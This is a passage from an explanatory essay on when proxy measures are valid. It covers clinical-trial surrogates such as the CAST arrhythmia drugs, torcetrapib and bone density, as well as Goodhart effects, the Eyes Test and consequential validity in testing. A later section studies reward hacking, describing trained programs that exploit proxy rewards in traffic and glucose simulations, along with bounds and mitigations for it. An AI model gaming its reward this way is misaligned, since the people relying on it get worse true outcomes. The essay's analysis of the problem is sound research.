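Finding out whether a drug helps patients live longer or avoid a broken hip can take thousands of patients and several years. Many trials therefore use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign that takes the place of the outcome patients care about. The surrogate is the proxy M, and the outcome is the goal G.

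Surrogates can save a lot of money. According to *Proxy Praxis: Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an analysis by the US think tank IFP, final-stage osteoporosis drug trials that count fractures typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and cost more than $500 million. A trial that measured bone density instead might need only 500 to 1,000 people.

### What a surrogate has to predict

A measurement can predict which patients will die without predicting how a drug will affect their risk of death. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, call it a common misconception that anything correlated with an outcome can replace it in a trial. A surrogate has to meet the stronger condition that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome.

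Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already given this idea a formal definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. If Z is the treatment a patient receives, the two main requirements are, in simplified form:

P(G | M, Z) = P(G | M)

P(G | M) ≠ P(G)

The first line means that once you know a patient's reading on M, knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict G. This rules out any effect of the treatment on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate. The second line means that M carries some information about G. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists Prentice's conditions as four criteria: the treatment affects the outcome, it affects the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome are related, and the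 surrogate fully accounts for the treatment's effect on the outcome.

On this definition, a measure is a surrogate only for a particular comparison of treatments. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records could help compare education programmes for preventing lung cancer, but would be useless for comparing pills meant to prevent it.

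The criteria are hard to verify. Researchers can check the first only with a treatment already known to affect the outcome, and a small trial may miss effects on the outcome that bypass the surrogate. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many measurements would qualify. He cited a large trial in which patients' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all improved relative to a control group, without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, a 2026 review, describes the definition as scientifically sound but impractical for most trials.

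### Irregular heartbeats

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent premature beats from the heart's lower chambers were more likely to die suddenly. Fleming and DeMets report that such arrhythmias were associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Maloney (1989) reports in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that premature beats predicted death regardless of how well the heart pumped.

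The drugs encainide and flecainide effectively suppressed abnormal heartbeats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for patients with dangerous or severe arrhythmias, but doctors also prescribed them widely for milder cases. By the manufacturers' estimate, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them in April 1989, although nobody had tested whether they helped patients live longer.

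The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did so in heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the study drugs to 2,309 patients and used portable heart monitors to see whether the beats stopped. One of three drugs suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned each to an active drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore improved on treatment in every patient compared. The table shows the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

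| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

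The drug companies already had records of more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs, but the records showed no sign of the danger, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990), an article on the interim results. When a heart-attack survivor dies suddenly, a doctor has little reason to blame the drug. Researchers needed a placebo group to see how many such patients would have died without it.

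Counting premature beats could also have led doctors to undervalue a good treatment. Maloney notes that beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, improved survival in these patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing premature beats.

### HDL cholesterol

HDL is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have less heart disease. According to NEJM Journal Watch, low HDL remains a risk factor even in patients who take statins and have little LDL, the "bad" kind. Raising HDL therefore seemed a reasonable way to protect them. Pfizer developed torcetrapib, which raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood.

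Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, tested torcetrapib in a trial of 15,067 people. Everyone took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%, both desired changes.

The trial was supposed to follow patients for an average of four and a half years. On 1 December 2006, its safety board counted 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the comparison group (Pink Sheet, 2006), and Pfizer abandoned the drug. In the final analysis, the risk of death was 58% higher with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher.

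The cause of the deaths is still uncertain. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, but this doesn't easily explain them. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), 0.9% of the patients whose blood pressure rose most died, compared with 1.5% of the rest. Patients weren't randomly assigned to a large or small rise, so the comparison doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt, and lowered potassium. Barter and colleagues found evidence of an effect unrelated to CETP, the drug's target, but could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful.

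Raising HDL may also have done less good than expected. An earlier trial had found that torcetrapib changed cholesterol as intended but did not slow the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. Bowman, Hopewell and colleagues, who tested another drug of this type in 30,449 people, note that earlier trials of such drugs had found either no effect on cardiovascular outcomes or harm.

### How a better reading can go with more deaths

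Suppose a drug improves a surrogate and thereby prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 patients, but also has a toxic effect, unrelated to the surrogate, that causes 3. On net, the drug causes 1 more death per 1,000, even though improving the surrogate saved lives.

The correlation between the surrogate and death can survive all this. In a hypothetical trial with two groups of 10,000 patients, only one group takes the drug. Without the drug, half the patients have a bad reading, and 4% of them die, compared with 2% of those with a good reading. The drug gives 1,000 patients a good reading instead of a bad one, which prevents 20 deaths, but its toxicity adds 0.3 percentage points to each treated patient's risk of death, which causes 30.

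| | Bad reading | Good reading | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 200 deaths among 5,000 (4.0%) | 100 deaths among 5,000 (2.0%) | 300 deaths |
| With the drug | 172 deaths among 4,000 (4.3%) | 138 deaths among 6,000 (2.3%) | 310 deaths |

The surrogate fails Prentice's first requirement because, at any given reading, patients who take the drug die more often than those who don't. A researcher who checked only whether readings correlate with death might still conclude that the surrogate was working, because in both the treated and untreated groups, patients with a good reading are about half as likely to die as those with a bad one.

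Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Toxicity is one explanation. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes another problem, which is that the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause. If damaged heart muscle produces both premature beats and sudden death, the correlation between them exaggerates how many deaths a drug can prevent by stopping the beats.

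Fleming and DeMets drew four diagrams of how a surrogate can mislead:

- The surrogate may not be part of the process that causes the outcome. In the example, improving it would then prevent no deaths, and the drug would cause 3 extra deaths per 1,000 instead of 1.
- The disease may harm patients in several ways, only one of which involves the surrogate. A drug that acts on that one alone will help less than the surrogate suggests.
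- The drug may work in a way the surrogate doesn't register. In a trial on children with a rare immune disorder, interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% without any detectable effect on the surrogates, which measured how well the children's cells killed bacteria.
- The drug may do something unrelated to the disease, like the toxic effect in the example. Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation.

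They apply these explanations to real drugs only as speculation, because doctors seldom understand all of a drug's effects, even after a trial has failed. But one set of results they describe is close to the worked example. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering diets and drugs, cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%.

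### Surrogates that have held up

Cholesterol was a much better proxy for survival in a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a statin. The drug lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about the same percentage, but deaths rose. The two drugs had different effects on the rest of the body, so the fall in cholesterol was misleading for torcetrapib.

In a trial of elderly patients, treatment based on low-dose diuretics, which make the body shed salt and water, lowered blood pressure, improved survival and reduced strokes and heart attacks. Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for these drugs, but in 1996 they would not extend that conclusion to calcium channel blockers, a newer type of drug. No completed randomized trial had shown that calcium channel blockers prevented heart disease in patients whose only problem was high blood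 pressure, and a study of past patients suggested that they might increase heart attacks.

One trial can't show whether a surrogate works for a whole class of drugs, so statisticians now compare results across many trials. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ. They then fit a line:

βᵢ = c + kαᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line explains. If it is high, a new drug's effect on the surrogate should give a good estimate of its effect on the outcome. In *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues measure this separately from individual-level association, which is whether patients with better readings have better outcomes. In the worked example, the individual-level association was strong, but the drug still did harm.

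Comparing trials can expose a poor surrogate. CD4 cells are immune cells that HIV destroys, and patients with few of them are more likely to develop AIDS. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 16 major AIDS trials. In 8 of them, treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death, and CD4 counts improved significantly in 7 of those 8. But the counts also improved in 6 of the 8 trials in which treatment did not slow progression, so an improved count hardly helped to identify the trials in which treatment worked.

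Bone density has failed as a surrogate for fracture risk with some drugs and worked with others. In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride increased the density of the lower spine by 35%, but women on fluoride had more fractures than the placebo group, both outside the spine (72 against 24) and in it (163 against 136). IFP explains that fluoride changes the chemistry of bone, making it denser but more brittle. Nearly all other osteoporosis drugs either slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate new growth, and both make bone stronger as well as denser.

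An academic project called SABRE tested bone density as a surrogate for fractures with those other drugs. It pooled the records of more than 150,000 people from 50 randomized trials and compared each treatment's effect on density with its effect on fractures. For both spinal and other fractures, at least one measure of density had an R² above 0.65 (a correlation of about 0.8). Up to about a third of the variation remains unexplained, but researchers often consider an R² this high strong evidence for a surrogate.

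On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted the percentage change in hip bone density over 24 months as a validated surrogate for fractures, but only in final-stage trials on post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) propose, in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, judging whether a drug is likely to reduce fractures by comparing the average 24-month change on the drug with the change on placebo.

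A high R² still applies only to the kinds of drug researchers have tried. Another drug that hardened bone the way fluoride does could raise density and cause fractures, whatever the results of earlier trials. The statistician Ariel Alonso and co-authors argue that validating a surrogate always requires biological and clinical knowledge as well as statistics.

### What regulators accept now

American law distinguishes surrogates "known to predict clinical benefit", which can support ordinary approval of a drug, from those only "reasonably likely" to predict it, which can support accelerated approval. In February 2026, for example, the FDA approved navepegritide for children with achondroplasia, a genetic condition that limits growth. According to HCPLive (2026), the approval relied on how fast the children grew as a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

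The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists both kinds of surrogate, with the type of drug each applies to. It includes LDL cholesterol for lipid-lowering drugs and blood pressure for drugs that treat high blood pressure by any mechanism, so the agency now accepts blood pressure more broadly than Fleming and DeMets did. The table includes neither HDL cholesterol nor premature heartbeats. The FDA decides each case separately and warns companies not to assume that it will accept a surrogate for one drug because it accepted it for another. If a surrogate supports an accelerated approval and later trials fail to find the expected benefit, the agency stops accepting it for that use.

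The agency lets a company use bone density to show that an osteoporosis drug works in men, but only after the drug has been shown to prevent spinal fractures in post-menopausal women. By then the agency knows that the drug doesn't weaken bones while making them denser.

Critics think the evidence behind many of the listed surrogates is thin. According to MDedge, a medical news service, Ramachandran and colleagues examined 37 surrogates from the table, all for diseases other than cancer. For most, they found no published meta-analysis linking the surrogate to an outcome that matters to patients. A missing meta-analysis doesn't prove that a surrogate fails, and the FDA may have other evidence. But outsiders can't easily check, because the table doesn't give the evidence for each entry, as one researcher complained to MDedge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* also says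 that reviews have found insufficient evidence for many surrogates that regulators treat as validated.

Better evidence on surrogates takes a long time to produce. SABRE took 12 years, although doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s and the trials it needed already existed. IFP found that bone density was the only surrogate to have completed the FDA's formal validation programme in nearly a decade. SABRE had about $2 million in funding over its 12 years, mostly from drug companies. Each company has little reason to pay for validating a surrogate because any company can use it once it is validated.

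### Causal Goodhart, or invalid from the start?

CAST looks like a clear case of causal Goodhart. Premature beats predicted death, doctors suppressed the beats, and patients did not live longer. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe three forms of it. In the first, a person acts on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who coaches pupils in general exam technique may raise their scores on two tests, but the scores then predict each other less well. In the second, a person acts on something between the goal and the proxy, which can move the proxy without affecting the goal. In the third, a person changes the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters the marks.

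If premature beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them resembles a teacher altering pupils' marks. This would explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why they killed people, since altering marks doesn't make pupils any more ignorant. None of Manheim and Garrabrant's three forms includes a separate harmful effect on the goal, although such an effect is the main problem in the worked example and probably was in the torcetrapib trial.

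Patients with premature beats or low HDL were at higher risk, and a doctor could rightly use either surrogate to identify them. The handshake rating, by contrast, never had any connection with being a good clerk. On the causal account of validity, a heart monitor was also a valid measure of premature beats.

But the trials relied on a different assumption, that a drug that improved the reading would help patients. For encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib, this was false from the first dose. In the worked example, the correlation between readings and deaths persists when patients take the drug, so there is no Goodhart effect, but the correlation never showed what the drug would do. The surrogates were therefore invalid from the start as proxies for judging these drugs.

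Even if giving a drug to raise a surrogate is itself optimization pressure, a claim about the drug's effect on survival can be false before anyone takes the drug, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The effect is a fact about the drug and the patients, and researchers can discover it in a trial before doctors prescribe the drug to 200,000 people.

The effect of smaller doses also distinguishes the two failures. Suppose the benefit and the harm in the worked example both shrink in proportion to the dose. Half a dose then prevents 1 death per 1,000 and causes 1.5, and no dose gives a net benefit, which is the pattern of a proxy that was bad from the start. If the toxicity appeared only at high doses, the drug would reduce deaths at a small dose but increase them at a large one, which would be a Goodhart effect. CAST compared the drugs with placebo rather than testing a range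 of doses, so its results can't show which pattern those drugs followed. They do show that better readings did not mean better survival at the doses doctors were using.

Causal Goodhart still has examples when these surrogates are classified as initially invalid. Manheim and Garrabrant describe someone who uses wind-speed measurements to decide where to build windmills. The first few windmills will probably produce about as much power as the measurements suggest, but many windmills in one area can slow the wind so much that the measurements no longer apply. Building fewer windmills would solve that problem, whereas halving the dose of the drug in the earlier example would still result in more deaths than giving patients nothing.

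## Can a proxy be valid in one range of cases and invalid in another?

Bone density is a good guide to fractures for most osteoporosis drugs but a bad one for fluoride, so its validity as a surrogate depends on the drug. Messick thought the validity of every test was conditional in the same way, because validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, which depends on the questions, the people taking the test and the circumstances. Whether that meaning holds for other groups and settings is "a persistent and perennial empirical question", so validation never ends. Researchers find the boundaries of a score's meaning by comparing results across tasks, occasions, raters and groups.

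Borsboom's causal definition makes validity a fact about the test, but even under that definition a test can be valid in one range and invalid in another. For example, heat moves the column in a mercury thermometer only while the mercury is liquid, and mercury freezes at about −39 °C.

### Reading minds from eyes

In each item of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, the test-taker sees a photograph of someone's eyes and chooses which of four words best describes what that person is thinking or feeling. *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test shows poor psychometric properties* (Higgins, Ross and colleagues, 2022) describes how the test's creators decided which answers were right. They took the photographs from magazines, picked a target word for each, and tried out 40 items on 225 people in Britain, 103 of them Cambridge students. They kept an item if at least half the people chose the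 target word and no more than a quarter chose any one wrong word.

An answer key based on one group's agreement may not be valid for a group that agrees on different answers. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have used the test in more than 1,500 studies and at least 39 languages. In one study in China, more than 60% of people chose a "wrong" word for one photograph and fewer than 30% chose the target word, so the researchers changed the key.

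How the answers relate to one another also varies between groups. *An evaluation of the reading the mind in the eyes test's psychometric properties* (Van Staden and Callaghan, 2021) found different patterns across ethnic and linguistic groups in South Africa, as Higgins and colleagues note in their paper on proxy failure. The 2022 study found different patterns among Americans with many autistic traits and those with few. This matters because the test's creators wanted to compare autistic people with others. If the items group together differently in two populations, a difference in total scores may not reflect a difference in any one ability.

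These results suggest that the test might be valid in some populations but not others. For example, *Development and validation of the Korean version* (Lee, Nam and Hur, 2020) found that dividing emotions into positive, negative and neutral fitted the answers of 200 young Korean adults well.

But the 2025 study suggests that the test is weak almost everywhere. Its nine samples ranged from 558 to 9,267 people, mostly White and from Britain, the United States and Canada, like the people the test was first tried on. Higgins and colleagues checked whether a single ability could explain the answers, and then whether the three kinds of emotion could. On one common index of fit, where a good model scores above 0.95, neither explanation scored above 0.88 in any sample. Other indices looked acceptable in most samples, but they tend to give good scores when the answers are only weakly related, as they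 were here. In the median sample, the average correlation between two items was 0.12. In all six samples with complete records of people's choices, at least two items failed the original rule about wrong answers.

Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues (2023), in *Sex and age differences in "theory of mind" across 57 countries*, report "robust validation" of the test's English version, supported by acceptable to good reliability across countries. But a test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues (2024), in *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*, replaced the original photographs of only White faces with a more varied set. Among more than 10,000 people, scores on the two versions agreed so closely that either could replace the other, so the White faces are probably not the main problem. However, both versions use the same method, and Campbell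 and Fiske would want agreement with a different one. In another study, people described the original photographs without seeing the four words, and fewer than 10% of their descriptions meant much the same as the target. The list of words may therefore supply much of what people seem to read in the eyes.

### Beyond the familiar range

Researchers deliberately used the Eyes Test on new populations, but in extremal Goodhart, optimization takes a proxy into unfamiliar cases without anyone intending it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart.

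Sometimes a proxy works in one range and fails in another because people have oversimplified a relationship that is the same in both. Suppose a clerk who types M words a minute produces M − M²/200 useful words, because faster typists make more mistakes for others to correct. Between 20 and 60 words a minute, useful output rises from 18 to 42, and a straight line fits it almost perfectly (the correlation is about 0.995). Extended to 140 words a minute, the line predicts 91 useful words, but the true figure is 42. A firm that has only seen typists in the lower range, and then recruits the fastest in the country, will get much less useful work than it expects.

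The other form is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself differs from one region to another. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up. The difference can also come from the instrument, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads low in winds stronger than it was built for.

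To put numbers on the gauge, let D be the set of cases with winds of up to 30 metres per second, and suppose that above this limit the gauge registers only a third of any extra speed. If M is the reading and G the true wind speed, then

G = M, when M is 30 or less

G = 30 + 3(M − 30), when M is more than 30

| Reading (m/s) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True wind speed (m/s) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

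The gauge is a valid measure of wind speed on D but not outside it. It still ranks places correctly outside D, so someone who only wants the windiest site can use it anywhere, but an engineer deciding how strong to build a turbine can use it only on D. The force of the wind rises with the square of its speed, so from a reading of 40 the engineer would calculate 1.8 times the force at 30, when the true force is four times the force at 30.

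An energy company that has used the gauge successfully in valleys may start choosing the sites with the highest readings. These will be on ridges, where its turbines will break. Selecting for high readings didn't change the gauge, which would have read 40 in a 60-metre-per-second wind on a ridge years earlier. The company could call this Goodhart's law because the readings were reliable until it began selecting for high ones.

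### Faults in places nobody looked

Manheim and Garrabrant treat the proxy and the goal as fixed functions, M(s) and G(s), of a system's state s. Selection means keeping only the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Raising c can remove states, but it does not change M or G in the states that remain. If the proxy is misleading among those states, it was already misleading there before anyone raised the threshold.

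Suppose the proxy M and the goal G are in the same units and M is never wrong by more than ε. Choosing the state with the highest M then gives a G at most 2ε below the best possible. The loss reaches 2ε if M overstates G by ε in the chosen state and understates it by ε in the best one. A loss larger than 2ε means that M was wrong by more than ε in at least one of those two states from the beginning. Some failures that people blame on optimization pressure therefore happen because the proxy was already invalid in cases nobody had checked.

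The rehearsed typing test seems different, because the same applicant could get a higher score without becoming a better clerk. But one could also describe applicants who have rehearsed as a new kind of case, for which the test was never valid. If we divide cases finely enough, we can describe every Goodhart effect as a proxy being applied to new cases for which it was never valid, rather than as a proxy becoming invalid.

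That way of speaking is consistent, but it hides a difference that matters to the firm. A wider survey of typists would have found the very fast ones, but no survey of ordinary applicants would have found people who had rehearsed the passage, because nobody had a reason to rehearse it until the firm used it for hiring. The firm could still have tested the effect of rehearsal by giving a few applicants the passage in advance, but only if it had thought of rehearsal first.

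### Valid wherever anyone uses it

One reply is that a proxy is valid if it works wherever people use it. A kitchen scale that is inaccurate above 5 kg is still a good kitchen scale, because cooks rarely weigh anything heavier. If a measure had to work in every case, no measure would be valid, and the word "valid" would be useless.

This seems right for a weather station that records the wind in a valley. The energy company's case is harder, because deciding to find the windiest sites in the country commits it to using the gauge on ridges, even if no one there has thought about ridges. As soon as the company made that decision, the gauge was invalid for its purpose, though still valid for the weather station's.

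People often can't tell in advance which cases optimization will produce. If "wherever people use it" includes those cases, nobody can call a proxy valid until the optimization is over. If it excludes them, a proxy can be valid and still fail badly as soon as someone optimizes it.

Knowing that a proxy works on some range is still useful. The company can keep building in valleys and trust its readings there, whereas the handshake rating didn't work for any group of applicants. A low correlation within a narrow range is weaker evidence of a bad proxy, because range restriction alone can produce it.

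### Fixing the range in advance

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking avoids some of this difficulty by specifying the range before optimization starts. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward only in situations that arise under the base policy, which later papers call a reference policy. In other situations, the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a program trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

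Earlier definitions were stricter. Under one, a proxy was safe from hacking only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Another limited how far the two could differ in any situation. Laidlaw and colleagues found that real proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. Average speed, for example, can be this wrong when cars stand still on a slip road. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely, so a check on ordinary driving would not reveal the fault.

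Under this definition, average speed was a real proxy that stopped tracking the intended goal under optimization. One could also say it was always invalid for cases with blocked slip roads. Both descriptions fit what happens on the road and differ only in which cases the designers should have considered. Whoever picks the base policy makes that choice. The definition also requires only a correlation above zero, so a reward with a correlation of 0.01 would qualify.

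Fixing the range allows Laidlaw and colleagues to prove a limit on how much harm optimization can do:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of its own reward, and r is the correlation under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much more time the trained program spends in situations that are rare under the base policy.

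Suppose r is 0.6, and the program spends half its time in situations that take up 10% of the base policy's time, but otherwise behaves like the base policy. Then χ² is about 1.8, and the formula rules out a loss only if the proxy reward has risen by at least 1.07 standard deviations. If those situations take up 1% of the base policy's time, χ² is about 24 and the required rise is 3.9 standard deviations. If they never occur under the base policy, the formula gives no guarantee at all.

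A program can leave the familiar range of situations even when its actions look almost the same as before. In the blood-glucose simulation, a program that gave slightly less insulin each time to save money let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Developers usually restrain chatbots by penalizing unusual actions, but Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalized programs for reaching unusual situations. In the glucose and pandemic simulations, penalizing unusual situations clearly improved on the base policy, while penalizing unusual actions did not.

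Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the argument further by asking what the true reward could be at worst, given its correlation with the proxy. Their formula is

gain in true reward ≥ r × gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 4, the earlier formula allows a loss of up to 1.00 standard deviation and this one allows up to 0.79. But both formulas reach zero at the same point, so the new one does not prove any more programs safe from a loss. It also holds only if the program stays in situations the reference policy reaches. Outside those situations, Liu and colleagues call the correlation requirement "vacuous", and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

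They trained programs against this worst case in the same five tasks. These programs had better worst-case results than those trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and remained competitive on the true reward. Programs trained by the earlier method still entered some situations the reference policy never visited. That earlier method uses a neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and the network had not been trained enough. More training greatly reduced the problem.

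Liu and colleagues excluded any run that entered an unvisited situation from the worst-case results, and reported separately how much time programs spent in such situations. The scores therefore measure a program's safety only within the familiar range. In the pandemic and glucose tasks they detected no unvisited situations, but they acknowledge that the network may have missed some.

Another approach is to let the program leave the range and then inspect what it did there. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) trains a program on the proxy, collects preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, uses them to correct the proxy, mainly where it gave too much reward, and then trains again. In simulations, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, presumably because the original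 proxy was already right about most situations. The preferences came from a formula with access to the true reward, whereas human judges would have to notice for themselves that the traffic was moving quickly because some cars were stuck on the slip road.

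## Do the effects of using a measure bear on its validity?

*On Consequential Validity*, an editorial in a journal of psychological assessment, describes an achievement test that covers the right material, gives reliable scores and predicts later grades. Teachers may still teach to the test and neglect the broader skill, and pupils who score badly may lose heart or drop out. Specialists in educational testing have argued for decades about whether such effects bear on the test's validity. If the effects do count, a Goodhart effect may be just another way for a measure to be invalid.

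### Where the harm comes from

"Consequential validity" is the usual name for the idea that the effects of using a measure count as evidence about its validity. People generally credit the idea to Messick, but he rejected the name because he didn't want a separate type of validity. He thought a theory of what a score means includes predictions about what will happen when people act on the score. Suppose a school uses a reading test to find pupils who need extra lessons. If the selected pupils learn nothing from the lessons, the school has some reason to doubt that low scores mean what it thought they meant.

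Messick counted a test's bad effects as evidence of invalidity only if they came from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. For instance, poor readers might fail a science test because its prose is difficult, and so lose their places on a science course. But if the scores are accurate and those pupils do know less science, Messick would call the loss of their places a problem of social policy, though it may still be unfair. The 2014 edition of the American testing standards makes the same distinction.

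Black patients missed out on extra care because spending understated how ill they were, and that harm counts against spending as a measure of need. By contrast, the lung-cancer model that predicts years of life added may give Black patients lower priority even when its predictions are right, so whether to use it is a policy question.

Good effects don't make a score valid either. Testers sometimes adjust the scores of minority groups to produce a fairer social outcome. Messick warns that these adjustments distort what the test originally measured and wants psychologists to distinguish them from valid assessment, whatever their purpose.

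### Starting from the use

Shepard gives a test's use a more central role. She defends the 2014 Standards, published by three American professional associations, which tie validity to a test's proposed uses. The wording may change, since AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced a committee to revise the document. Shepard argues that nobody can settle what a score means before considering its use, because designers start from the use. A reading test for planning one child's lessons needs reliable scores on separate skills, while a test for comparing countries needs content that is fair to each country's curriculum.

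Shepard traces this view partly to the civil rights movement and to two court cases. In *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's intelligence tests, Chief Justice Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

The other case, *Larry P. v. Riles*, concerned Black children in California with IQ scores below 75. Their school district put them in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", claiming that they could not benefit from ordinary lessons. In 1972 a court issued an injunction against using IQ tests for these placements. Black children were far more over-represented in such classes in California, which relied mainly on IQ tests, than in states that used achievement tests and teachers' evaluations. The judge also accepted that a wrong placement did irreparable harm, because the classes concentrated on social skills and grooming and exposed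 children to ridicule. The tests weren't valid for deciding which children could benefit from ordinary lessons, though Shepard allows that they might have been valid measures of intelligence in some other setting.

In 1982 a national panel led by Heller, Holtzman and Messick argued for judging an assessment by how well it helps move a child towards suitable educational goals. By that standard, even a good test of reading comprehension is not valid for placing children in special classes if the classes don't help them.

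Shepard takes another example from Michael Kane, a validity theorist. A college uses an algebra test to send low scorers to a remedial course and high scorers straight to calculus. Suppose the remedial course would raise every student's calculus mark by ten points. The test may measure algebra perfectly and predict calculus marks well, but that is no reason to think that only low scorers would benefit from the course. The college would need evidence that low scorers gain more from the course than high scorers would. The health-care programme lacked the same kind of evidence about its patients.

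A test can also have several proposed uses, and each needs its own evidence. Supporters of "through-year" tests, for example, expect them to help teachers as well as hold schools to account. The Center for Assessment's *Face It* argues that a proper evaluation of such claims has to include the tests' consequences. However, Shepard doesn't treat every fact about a test as part of its validity. A test's price is a separate matter, but it is a validity problem if pupils write badly only because they are unfamiliar with the computer.

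### Keeping truth and ethics apart

The education researcher James Popham agreed that the effects of tests deserve attention, but in 1997 he called consequential validity the wrong concept. *A Misunderstood Grail* (Popham, 2008) defines validity as the accuracy of an inference about a test-taker based on a score. A teacher might infer from 30 correct answers out of 40 that a pupil has mastered about 75% of the reading skills a test covers. Officials might then infer that the pupil's teacher taught those skills well. If family background strongly affects the scores, the inference about the pupil can be accurate and the inference about the teacher wrong. *Consequential Validity and the Transformation of Tests* makes a related complaint that nobody has validated the use of pupils' scores to evaluate teachers.

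Popham's definition covers much of what worries Shepard. Duke Power inferred from intelligence tests who would do well in better jobs, and the California district inferred from IQ scores which children could not learn in ordinary classes. Both inferences lacked support, and a critic can say so without mentioning any harm. But the district also claimed that the children would be better off in special classes. That is a claim about the effects of using the scores, so nobody can check it without finding out what happened to the children.

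Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, would treat that claim as separate from validity, because he reserves the word "validity" for what a score means, not whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Suppose a state makes pupils pass a biology exam before they can graduate. Evidence that the rule persuades more pupils to stay in school wouldn't show that the exam matches the biology curriculum, and even a perfect match wouldn't alone justify withholding a diploma. Cizek quotes a comparison with a blood test for prostate cancer, where the accuracy of a high reading is separate from the consequences of any treatment that follows.

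Cizek thinks that nobody can combine evidence about meaning and evidence about use into a single judgment, because strong evidence about one can't make up for weak evidence about the other. He adds that nobody ever has. Shepard replies that Cizek is looking for one publication, when such judgments come from whole programmes of research, including the work of the 1982 panel.

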